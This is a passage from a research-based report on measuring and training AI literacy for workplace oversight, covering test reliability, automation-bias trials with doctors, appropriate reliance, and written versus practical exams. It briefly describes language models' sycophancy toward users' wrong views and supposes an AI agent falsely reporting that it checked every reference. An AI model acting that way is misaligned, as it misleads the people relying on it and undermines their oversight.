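Test developers usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues) reports alpha for a long and a short test for students. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) reports it for AICOS, a longer test for adults. Verí gives the figures for the 12-question form of AICOS, which the AICOS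 team published in 2026.

| Test | Questions | Sample | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornberger test | 28 | 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US | 0.74 |
| Its short form (AILIT-S) | 10 | Half of those students | 0.61 |
| GLAT | 20 | 355 higher education students | 0.80 |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.83 |
| AICOS short form | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.71 |
| Zhang and colleagues' test | 18 | 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan | 0.85 |

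These values are high enough for comparing groups, but certifying individuals requires higher ones. The average AICOS score was about 29 out of 51, with a standard deviation of about 7.6. At a reliability of 0.83, the margin of error on one person's score is about six points either way. If an employer set the pass mark at 30, many people near it would pass or fail by luck.

The ten-question Hornberger test is much less precise. Someone with an average score could have a true ability anywhere from roughly the 11th to the 89th percentile. Hornberger and colleagues recommend it only for groups and strongly advise using the long version for formal certification. Vendors will still be tempted to use the short version because it takes under five minutes.

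GLAT is most precise for people with somewhat below-average knowledge and less precise for the most knowledgeable. It is therefore better at identifying staff who need training than at identifying those who know the most.

None of these figures shows where to set a pass mark. The median score on the short form of AICOS is 8 out of 12. An employer can use that to compare an employee with other German-speaking adults, but not to decide whether a score of 8 is enough to oversee a recruitment tool.

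A pass mark would also affect occupations differently. In the AICOS sample, people in informatics and data science averaged 31.7 points, and people in health and care averaged 26.8. Markus and colleagues count the higher scores of people with a computer science background as evidence that the test works, which is reasonable for a test of AI knowledge. But a hospital that required 30 points would probably fail a larger share of its nurses than of its programmers, and these data don't show that the nurses use AI less safely.

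### People's ratings of themselves

An employer may prefer self-ratings to a test because they are quick and nobody can fail them. They would be an acceptable substitute if people could roughly judge their own knowledge.

Verí combined three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a knowledge test. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. At 0.055, self-ratings account for 0.3% of the variation in test scores, and the data are compatible with no relationship.

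The three studies had 2,765 participants in total, but all came from one research programme, involved German-speaking adults and used MAILS or its short form, so the result may not hold for SNAIL or for other populations. The correlations were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 in the AICOS sample of 514, and 0.05 in the sample of 2,131 for the AICOS short form.

The largest study carries 77% of the weight, and its published figures are inconsistent. It reports a p-value of 0.11, but a correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people should give about 0.02. The reported p-value would fit a sample of about 1,000. Perhaps only some participants completed both measures, but the article doesn't explain the discrepancy. Verí kept the study and assumed the full sample. Without that study, the pooled correlation is 0.107, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.83, which is too wide to be informative.

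Even the highest of the three correlations, 0.21, is far too low for self-ratings to replace a test. Correcting the AICOS correlation for the unreliability of both the test and the self-rating scale raises it only from 0.04 to 0.05, so noisy measurement doesn't explain the low figures.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same relationship among the Taiwanese teachers. They built their self-ratings and their test on the same framework, so the two are less likely to have disagreed simply because they covered different topics. The 12 correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. For example, teachers' ratings of their own AI ethics correlated at 0.11 with their scores on practical and ethical use. When Verí added the average of the 12 to the earlier studies, the pooled figure rose to 0.079, and its interval still included zero.

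Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Zhang and colleagues grouped the teachers by their pattern of scores and found 43 who rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, and 59 who rated themselves low but scored near the average. A school that certified teachers on their self-ratings would tend to pass the first group and fail the second.

The paper doesn't settle whether AI courses make people overconfident. Of the 186 teachers who had already learned about AI literacy, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored around average or below. The paper is inconsistent about the other teachers. According to its results section, overestimation appeared only among teachers who had learned about AI literacy, but according to its discussion, overestimation was milder among them than among the others. Even if the results section is right, the reason may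 be that confident teachers are keener to take AI courses.

Employers can use self-ratings to find out who feels unsure about a new system and offer those people help.

### Do the scores predict what people do with AI?

Jin and colleagues compared GLAT scores with performance on a task done with a chatbot. They recruited 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds and showed them charts of two nurses' activity in a simulation, such as how the nurses spent their time and whom they talked to. Each student wrote 100 words about the charts and answered six multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again with new data and a chatbot's help.

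The researchers then used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is related to a result when the other factors are held constant. A GLAT score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chatbot-assisted score 0.22 standard deviations higher (p = 0.040). General skill at reading charts had a stronger association (0.32). Students' ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT had a slightly negative association with their results (−0.16), which could be due to chance.

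This is better evidence than most AI literacy tests have, and it suggests that knowledge scores are more useful than self-ratings. It is also fragile, because with 83 students the 95% confidence interval for the 0.22 estimate runs from about 0.01 to 0.43.

General ability may explain part of the relationship. The analysis adjusted for students' scores without the chatbot, but these hardly predicted their scores with it (0.10), although the two tasks were nearly the same. Either a task this short measures ability poorly, or the chatbot did much of the students' work. In both cases, the adjustment removes less of the influence of general ability than it appears to.

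The study provides very little evidence about safety. The researchers had designed the chatbot to look up relevant information so that it would make fewer errors, and they counted how many answers students got right, not how many chatbot errors students caught. A student who copied a correct answer got the same credit as one who checked it first. The students had no customer data to protect or recommendation to overrule. They had also just taken a test about AI.

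Markus and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 as the "predictive validity" of AICOS. The outcome was a five-question quiz, mainly on IT knowledge, that participants took in the same survey, so the correlation shows only that people who do well on one technical test tend to do well on another. Markus and colleagues also warn that knowledge is often only weakly correlated with behaviour, and they call for measures of what people do with AI.

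There is also some evidence that the ability to work well with AI is partly separate from the ability to solve problems alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then with one of two language models, and the researchers used these answers to estimate each person's ability alone and with AI.

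The highest correlation between ability with AI and ability without it was 0.64, and allowing for uncertainty it could be as high as 0.79. Even at 0.79, 38% of the variation in ability with AI (1 − 0.79²) can't be predicted from ability without it. People whose prompts showed they were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, but did no better without it.

If this holds for office work, an employer can't assume that its best accountant will also be the best at accounting with a chatbot. The participants didn't take an AI literacy test, so the results don't show that such tests miss this ability. GLAT or AICOS might capture some of it.

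Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed data on 1,621 people, some of whom received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't discuss it. Such advice is closer to the recruiter's ranked list. People with advice did better on average than people without it, but worse on every question the AI got wrong. Those with advice also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, at most nearly as much as they differed in their own judgement.

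A person who accepts everything the AI says will do well if the test's AI is usually right and badly if it is often wrong, so her score depends partly on how many errors the test designer has put in.

The most relevant evidence on checking comes from a self-rating scale of critical thinking in AI use. According to Verí, Lau and colleagues (2026) developed the 13-item scale through six studies with 1,341 participants. It covers verification, motivation to understand, and reflection. People who scored higher checked AI output more often and in more ways. In a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool, they also judged more accurately whether claims were true. Verí reports the direction of these relationships but not their strength, so it's hard to say how useful the scale would be for picking out individuals.

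This scale may do better than MAILS because people can probably report whether they usually look up a source more accurately than they can judge how well they understand AI. But it would make a poor certificate exam, because anyone who wants to pass can claim to always look up sources.

Other studies link AI literacy to attitudes or to what people report about themselves. Verí cites a knowledge test validated with 800 Israeli adults, in which people who knew more about judging AI-generated information trusted generative AI less. Lower trust might make them more careful, or just lead them to avoid a useful tool. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students and found that AI literacy helped predict how they relied on chatbots, from strategic use to dependence. The paper describes this as the effect of "actual AI skills",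 but the students rated their own literacy, so the finding is weak evidence about knowledge tests.

In Hossain's study, the strategic users, who were the most deliberate and critical, scored lowest on the outcome measures. Those measures covered what students had achieved by using AI, so students who used it sparingly were bound to score low. An employer that measures AI literacy by how often staff use its chatbot would make the same mistake.

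### What the tests leave out

Verí also classified the content of AI literacy measures and related instruments under four headings. The ratings for some of them look like this:

| Instrument | Knowledge and use | Checking claims | Relying on AI appropriately | Controlling AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAILS | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| SNAIL | Strong | Partial | Weak | None |
| Hornberger test | Strong | Partial | None | None |
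| GLAT | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| AICOS and its short form | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Lau and colleagues' scale | Partial | Strong | Partial | None |

These ratings are one person's judgements, with no second rater. The instruments come from a targeted search that ended in August 2026, so Verí may have missed some. The ratings describe which topics an instrument covers, so a "strong" rating doesn't mean that the instrument requires people to demonstrate the skill.

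GLAT shows that even a good knowledge test can have large gaps. Its 20 questions include some on verification and privacy, but none requires test-takers to find an error in a piece of AI output or decide whether to overrule a particular recommendation or stop a system. Under the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to make those decisions.

The last column of the table matters more as employers adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can take actions such as sending emails or changing files. Suppose the retail chain replaces its ranking tool with an agent that reads the applications, writes to candidates and updates their records. The recruiter now has to make decisions that the older tests never considered:

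- She has to decide how much access the agent needs. It should probably see the files for this vacancy but not the whole personnel system.
- If she learns halfway through that the advertisement gave the wrong working hours, she has to notice that the agent's plan no longer makes sense and stop it.
- If the agent has mixed up two candidates' records, she has to choose between correcting them and going back to an earlier copy.
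- When it reports that it has checked every reference, she needs to look for evidence that it did.
- If several agents are working on the same vacancy, she has to keep them from overwriting each other's changes.

Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers this whole set of skills. Two measures come closest. One, from US Navy robotics training, used a realistic work scenario, which revealed more about applied AI literacy than general tests did. The other scores how well teams of people and AI agents work together in a game. Neither is a general test that an employer could give to a recruiter. Verí proposes a four-layer workplace assessment that would include such skills, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

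A written exam could cover some of this, such as which permissions an agent needs for a given task. It would be harder to test in writing whether she would notice that a plan had gone wrong while the agent was carrying it out. She can review a ranked list before anything happens to the candidates, but an agent may have sent 385 rejections by the time she opens its report.

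## What trained people do when the AI is wrong

Researchers can test whether trained people catch AI errors by putting known errors into the AI's output and seeing who accepts them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, which a team based in Lahore ran in the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Few employers are likely to offer their staff that much training under Article 4.

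Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's advice or ignore it. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps.

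Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained people remain vulnerable to AI errors, but every doctor in it was trained, so we can't tell whether training made them less vulnerable. Untrained doctors might also have lost 28 points on the flawed cases, or they might have lost 45.

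### How much of the loss is automation bias

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the 28 points reflects automation bias. A doctor who gets flawed advice can do worse because the error misleads her, which is automation bias, or because she lacks the help that good advice would have given her.

The same team's earlier trial suggests the lost help could matter a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors worked through similar cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. (The study later appeared in *Nature Health*, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences.) Doctors with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups had been trained, so the trial measured the effect of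 access to AI.

Good advice raised scores by about 28 points compared with either flawed advice or none. The trials may have used different cases, so the match could be a coincidence. But the doctors who got flawed advice may have done roughly as well as they would have alone, and the paper goes too far when it attributes the whole loss to automation bias.

A cleaner measurement needs each physician's own answer before she sees the AI's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' unaided answers with those they gave with a language model's help. The help raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, she kept her correct answer only 64.6% of the time.

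Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medical software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

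Years of reading mammograms therefore gave some protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found something similar in education. When the AI labelled an example wrongly, tutors also got it wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people recruited online. The protection in both studies probably came from knowledge of the work itself, which an AI literacy course doesn't teach.

### Appropriate reliance

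The obvious remedy for automation bias is to make people more suspicious, but suspicion has costs of its own. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail at this in two ways:

- Over-reliance is accepting wrong output. The recruiter invites the top fifteen applicants and misses the strong candidate in 212th place.
- Under-reliance is rejecting correct output. She distrusts the system, goes by her first impression of each CV instead, and drops a good candidate whom it had rightly ranked third.

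Both mistakes deprive a good candidate of an interview. A doctor who dismisses a correct AI warning can harm a patient as badly as one who accepts a false reassurance. In the first Lahore trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it, a hint that they relied on it too little. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since a language model will list supporting and opposing findings at greater length than a doctor with 75 minutes will.

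Under-reliance can also be the more common failure. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in about 4%. Those shares depend on how often ChatGPT was wrong, so they don't show that students are generally too sceptical.

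A change that makes people accept less AI output will usually both reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. A safety course should improve discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that people can override an AI often without being good at telling when it is wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. Only about a third of those overrides were justified, compared with the quarter that would have been justified if participants had overridden at random. Participants made the right choice in 64% of trials, but would have done so in 75% if they had accepted everything.

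The experiment also varied how the AI presented its advice. In one version, people accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. In another, they accepted 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The second version made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

### Trained and untrained people

A mandate's supporters need a comparison between trained and untrained people who face the same AI errors. Puppart and Aru (2025) made this comparison on a very small scale in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other only introduced ChatGPT and its strengths.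 The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

Pupils who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the control group. With so few pupils, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of 13. Pupils who had read the text also rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19% in the control group, which was a clearer result.

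Overall, the trained pupils responded correctly to 57% of the recommendations and the untrained pupils to 62%. If the pupils had behaved the same way with a more accurate AI that was right nine times out of ten, the figures would have been 62% and 77%.

The experiment probably overstates under-reliance. Pupils who declined a recommendation from ChatGPT could solve the puzzle themselves, but the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. If a pupil declined because she wanted to work it out first, and then reached the same answer, she could not give it. She was counted as under-reliant, although an AI literacy teacher would want her to work it out first.

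Even when pupils rejected a wrong recommendation, they usually didn't find the right answer. Of the 69 times they rejected one, they went on to choose the right answer 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time. The recruiter might similarly sense that a ranking is wrong and still replace it with a poor shortlist of her own.

Other studies of short texts found better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite Chiang and Yin, who warned people that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data. This warning is more useful than a general one because it tells people when to expect errors. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) reports that people in Chiang and Yin's research relied on models that performed well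 and withheld trust when the output was uncertain or flawed. That is appropriate reliance, and a reason not to generalise from 36 pupils.

### When a warning is enough

Even a one-sentence warning about AI error can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI misclassified one in six samples, all of the same kind. Only some participants read a warning first.

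| Experiment | Participants | Warning | Errors where the AI was wrong: warned | Errors where the AI was wrong: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 students | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 198 adults recruited online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | 243 adults recruited online | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

Another group in the first experiment read the same information worded differently, that 80% of the recommendations were correct. They made errors on 20% of these samples, which was not a statistically significant difference from the unwarned group. The third experiment repeated the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. People in the third experiment who worked without AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong. The AI made people about eight times as likely to err on them, whether or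 not they had been warned.

The warning did help after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had used the AI without a warning kept making its mistake on 24% of the samples. Warned people did so on 15%, which was not significantly different from the rate among people who had never used the AI.

In the first experiment, the unwarned participants estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and both informed groups' estimates were further from it. The unwarned participants would have done well on an exam question about the system's reliability, yet they followed its wrong advice more often than any other group.

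*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), by contrast, found that telling people to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice made them perform worse. The 131 participants sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out, or tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The supposed AI's advice got worse partway through, but participants reported trusting it more afterwards than before.

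The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Anyone can see whether a tissue sample is mostly dark, so a person who decides to check will find the error. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the warnings also caused few extra mistakes on the other samples. With an AI-generated face, even a very suspicious person can have no idea whether the advice is right. If this explanation is correct, general AI literacy should help most with output that staff can easily check, such as a notice period in a contract.

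### A school workshop and a lesson on sycophancy

A longer course can teach people how to act on their doubts. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

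The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% among the 40 pupils who had not. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether its answers were correct. Their final answers averaged 11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others.

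Pupils' ratings of their own AI use and thinking habits predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores. The correlation between the AI self-ratings and final scores was 0.01, which fits the weak results for self-ratings among adults.

These results are encouraging, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. It is also unclear how much the workshop improved pupils' ability to tell good prompts from weak ones. The workshop group accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts too, and it scored higher on a standard measure of this ability, but not significantly (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed, which would still be a real achievement for a safety course.

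Some AI errors start with the user, because language models tend to agree with the person using them even when that person is wrong. This tendency is called sycophancy. If the recruiter prefers the wrong candidate and tells a chatbot so before asking for its opinion, the chatbot may repeat her mistake in better wording.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether training helps with this. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice after. Everyone watched a video on general AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting tips, and the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

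After the specific training, the AI was much less likely to put a user's wrong items in the same positions as the user had (an odds ratio of 0.26 relative to the other group). But it repeated those items somewhere in its ranking just as often. The training changed how people prompted enough to alter the AI's answers, but their final rankings were no more accurate. As in Lahore, everyone in the experiment was trained, so it compares two kinds of training and can't show what AI literacy itself achieves.

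### Changing the tool

An employer can also change what the AI system shows people. The study of 46 physicians suggests that this can have larger effects than any of the courses. Physicians who had been right on their own resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it came with one. Citations also helped physicians who had been wrong, who adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without.

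Citations made physicians more trusting whether the AI was right or wrong, much as the Estonian text made pupils more suspicious in both cases. An employer that adds citations to its AI system as a safety feature could therefore lead staff to accept more errors. A cue is useful only if it is more common or stronger when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and the employer should check this before relying on the cue.

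The figures also make it harder to justify certifying individuals. If a citation can weaken people's resistance to errors this much, a person's score on a test with planted errors depends heavily on how the system displays its answers. Someone could pass with one version of a system and accept most of its errors after the supplier's next update.

According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement deferred to it more. An employer could therefore set up the ranking tool to show its order only after the recruiter has read and rated a sample of applications. This works on every vacancy, even for staff who have forgotten their training. But it takes time, and a rushed recruiter would probably click through the sample without reading it.

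Feedback looks promising both as a tool feature and as training. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied on a language model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial. They relied less on unhelpful models once they learned the right answers. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people who got immediate feedback could learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence, even if the AI was wrong more often when it claimed to be more confident.

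A course could use this by having staff judge many real outputs from their own system and telling them after each one whether they judged it correctly. They would learn where that system fails, which is hard to learn from a general text on hallucination. The lesson may not last, because most jobs provide little such feedback. The recruiter might eventually hear that someone she hired was a bad choice, but she will almost never find out how well the candidate ranked 212th would have run the shop.

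## Practical exams compared with written ones

People who know about automation bias still accept an AI's errors, so a practical test is an obvious alternative to a written exam. Hiring research shows no clear advantage for practical tests, but its averages for the two kinds of test come from different studies. A few professions give the same people both kinds of exam and record what happens to them afterwards, which allows a fairer comparison.

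### Anaesthesiologists who passed only the written exam

American anaesthesiologists take two exams to become certified. The first is a written test, mainly of knowledge. Those who pass can take an oral exam, in which they explain how they would manage particular patients, including if something unexpected happened. The candidates don't treat anyone, so this is only partly a practical test. The oral exam is one level above the written test on Miller's pyramid, at "knows how" instead of "knows".

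*Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations to Predict Actions* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2017) followed 49,278 doctors who began training in anaesthesiology between 1971 and 2011. By May 2014, state medical boards had acted against the licences of 2,142 of them. The table compares each group's rate of licence actions with the rate among doctors who passed both exams at the first attempt, so a hazard ratio of 2 means twice that rate.

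| Exam results | Doctors | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both at the first attempt | 28,300 | 1 |
| Passed both, with several attempts at the oral | 5,026 | 1.19 (1.01 to 1.40) |
| Passed both, with several attempts at the written | 5,371 | 1.41 (1.23 to 1.63) |
| Passed both, with several attempts at each | 2,991 | 1.59 (1.35 to 1.88) |
| Passed only the written | 1,842 | 3.51 (2.87 to 4.29) |
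| Passed neither | 3,036 | 3.60 (3.14 to 4.13) |
| Did not finish training | 2,712 | 5.43 (4.73 to 6.23) |

Doctors who passed only the written exam had almost the same safety record as those who passed neither exam (p = 0.81), so passing the written exam alone was not enough to identify a safer doctor. Only doctors who also passed the oral exam did much better. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that the oral exam assesses something important that the written exam misses.

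The results for repeated attempts fit this conclusion less well. Among doctors who eventually passed both exams, those who needed repeated attempts at the oral were hardly more likely to be disciplined than those who passed both the first time. Doctors who needed repeated attempts at the written exam were slightly more likely to be disciplined, although the two confidence intervals overlap.

Selection could explain part of the threefold difference, because doctors can fail or miss the oral exam for reasons unrelated to their clinical judgement. Substance use was the most common known reason for losing a licence, and a doctor with an addiction may fail the oral exam or never take it. Zhou and colleagues also counted discipline from the start of clinical training, so some doctors may have been disciplined first and missed the exam as a result.

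Their figures show that about 30 in every 1,000 men who passed only the written exam had been disciplined by a board within five years of starting training, six times the rate among men who passed both exams at the first attempt. Between the tenth and thirtieth years, the figures were about 89 and 45 per 1,000, a twofold difference. Early trouble therefore probably inflates the hazard ratio of 3.51, but it can't easily explain a twofold difference so much later.

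The study also can't show that the written exam is useless. Doctors had to pass it before they could take the oral exam, so every doctor in the safest group had passed both. And Zhou and colleagues recorded only whether doctors passed the written exam, whereas the studies of internists found that discipline became steadily rarer as written scores rose.

Doctors with at least one unsatisfactory supervisor's report during training also had almost three times the rate of licence actions of doctors with none, even after adjustment for exam results (hazard ratio 2.96). But the finer ratings that supervisors gave newly trained hospitalists did not predict their patients' survival. Supervisors may be better at recognising serious problems than at ranking competent doctors.

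The American Board of Anesthesiology, which sets both exams, paid for the study and employs three of its authors.

### Canadian doctors and simulated patients

Medicine's most developed practical exam is the multi-station clinical exam, in which every candidate does the same series of short tasks. The version Canada introduced for licensing in 1993 had 20 cases. In each, the candidate spent five or ten minutes with a standardised patient, usually an actor trained to present the same problem to everyone. A doctor watched and filled in a checklist of what the candidate asked and examined. The candidate then wrote short answers about the diagnosis and treatment.

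In three or four of the cases, examiners also marked how she communicated. For example, she might have to talk to a terminally ill patient who was refusing treatment. Candidates lost marks if they were condescending or ignored the patient's answers.

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took this exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 the regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them. Doctors with communication scores in the bottom quarter had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the top quarter.

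All of these doctors had also taken a long written exam, so the researchers could compare the two exams. The table shows how much higher the complaint rate was for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower.

| Score | Relative complaint rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Practical exam, overall | 1.19 (1.00 to 1.42) |
| Communication | 1.38 (1.18 to 1.62) |
| Taking a history and examining the patient | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
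| Diagnosis and treatment answers | 1.02 (0.88 to 1.19) |
| Written exam, overall | 1.39 (1.14 to 1.70) |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.25 (1.03 to 1.50) |
| Clinical decisions | 1.51 (1.25 to 1.84) |

The practical exam as a whole predicted complaints less well than the written exam did. Communication was the only part of it that predicted anything. The checklist scores were unrelated even to complaints about the quality of care.

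The best predictor was a written test of clinical decisions. It had 36 to 40 short cases, with questions only about the points in each case where a doctor's mistake could affect the patient. Candidates wrote in their answers or chose from a menu, and they lost marks for harmful actions as well as omissions.

The communication score correlated only 0.14 with the written exam, and it still predicted complaints after the researchers adjusted for the clinical decisions score (relative rate 1.32). A regulator that already had the written exam would therefore have learned more by adding the communication cases, even though they were no better than the best written questions.

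Using complaints as the outcome may favour a communication test, since patients notice rudeness more easily than a missed diagnosis. About half of the upheld complaints concerned attitude or communication. For complaints about the quality of care, it is unclear whether adding the communication score to the clinical decisions score improved predictions.

### Why one task is not enough

The main weakness of a practical exam is that performance on one task predicts performance on another poorly. Tamblyn and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.41 for the communication score, based on three or four cases. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, shows what this implies for other numbers of cases. If r is the reliability of one case and n is the number of cases, the reliability of the whole test is

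nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Working backwards from 0.41 with 3.5 cases gives an r of about 0.17. This is also the expected correlation between a doctor's scores on any two cases, so how well she talks to one patient accounts for only 3% of the variation in how well candidates talk to the next. The formula gives these estimates for longer tests:

| Cases | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.44 |
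| 10 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.80 |

The exam's scores have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so a reliability of 0.41 means a margin of error of about 150 points either way. An average communicator could easily score in the top or bottom quarter. With 20 cases, the margin would still be almost 90 points. Tamblyn and colleagues say an exam needs roughly 10 to 14 communication cases before anyone uses the score to pass or fail people, and the Medical Council of Canada increased the number of cases accordingly.

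Part of the reason is that people know some problems better than others. A doctor may be good with anxious parents but bad with teenagers. Actors and examiners also vary, and someone can have a bad ten minutes. Written cases have the same problem. Even 36 to 40 clinical decision cases had a reliability of only 0.64, while the multiple-choice part, with about 450 questions, reached 0.91. Multiple-choice exams are reliable largely because candidates can answer so many questions in a day.

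Low reliability also makes a test look less predictive than it could be. A rough correction (dividing the logarithm of the relative rate by the square root of the reliability) raises the figure for communication from 1.38 to about 1.65 and the figure for clinical decisions from 1.51 to about 1.67. With enough cases, the communication test might predict complaints about as well as the most predictive written questions.

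An employer might test a recruiter by planting one error in an AI summary. Whether or not she catches it, the employer learns very little about how she would handle the next error, because the test has only one case.

### The cost of watching people

For each candidate, marking twenty cases of five or ten minutes takes 100 to 200 minutes of a doctor's time, and the actors spend as long performing them. For 1,000 candidates, the doctors alone need about 1,700 to 3,300 hours, not counting the time to mark written answers. A computer can mark 1,000 multiple-choice papers at almost no cost.

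The benefit is harder to estimate. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the upheld complaints, or about 70, would not have occurred if the quarter of doctors with the lowest communication scores had drawn complaints at the same rate as everyone else. Even if the exam had led all those doctors to improve that much, 3,424 people would have taken it, or about 49 for each complaint prevented. About 90% of the upheld complaints ended in a warning. The exam could still be worth its cost if poor communication also does harm that patients never report.

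The United States added a similar exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, to its licensing requirements in 2004. Critics objected to the cost and pointed out that nobody had shown that a one-day exam could predict later practice. The organisers suspended it in 2020 because of the pandemic and announced in January 2021 that it would not return, though the written Steps continued.

The end of the exam is imperfect evidence of whether it was worth its cost, because an exam that puts candidates in small rooms with actors was bound to be among the first to stop in the pandemic. But the organisers could have brought it back, and they might have hesitated because so few candidates fail. In Tamblyn's Canadian study, only 6.7% of the doctors failed at the first attempt. An exam that nearly everyone passes screens out few people, so most of its benefit has to come from what candidates learn while preparing for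 it.

### Spotting danger on film

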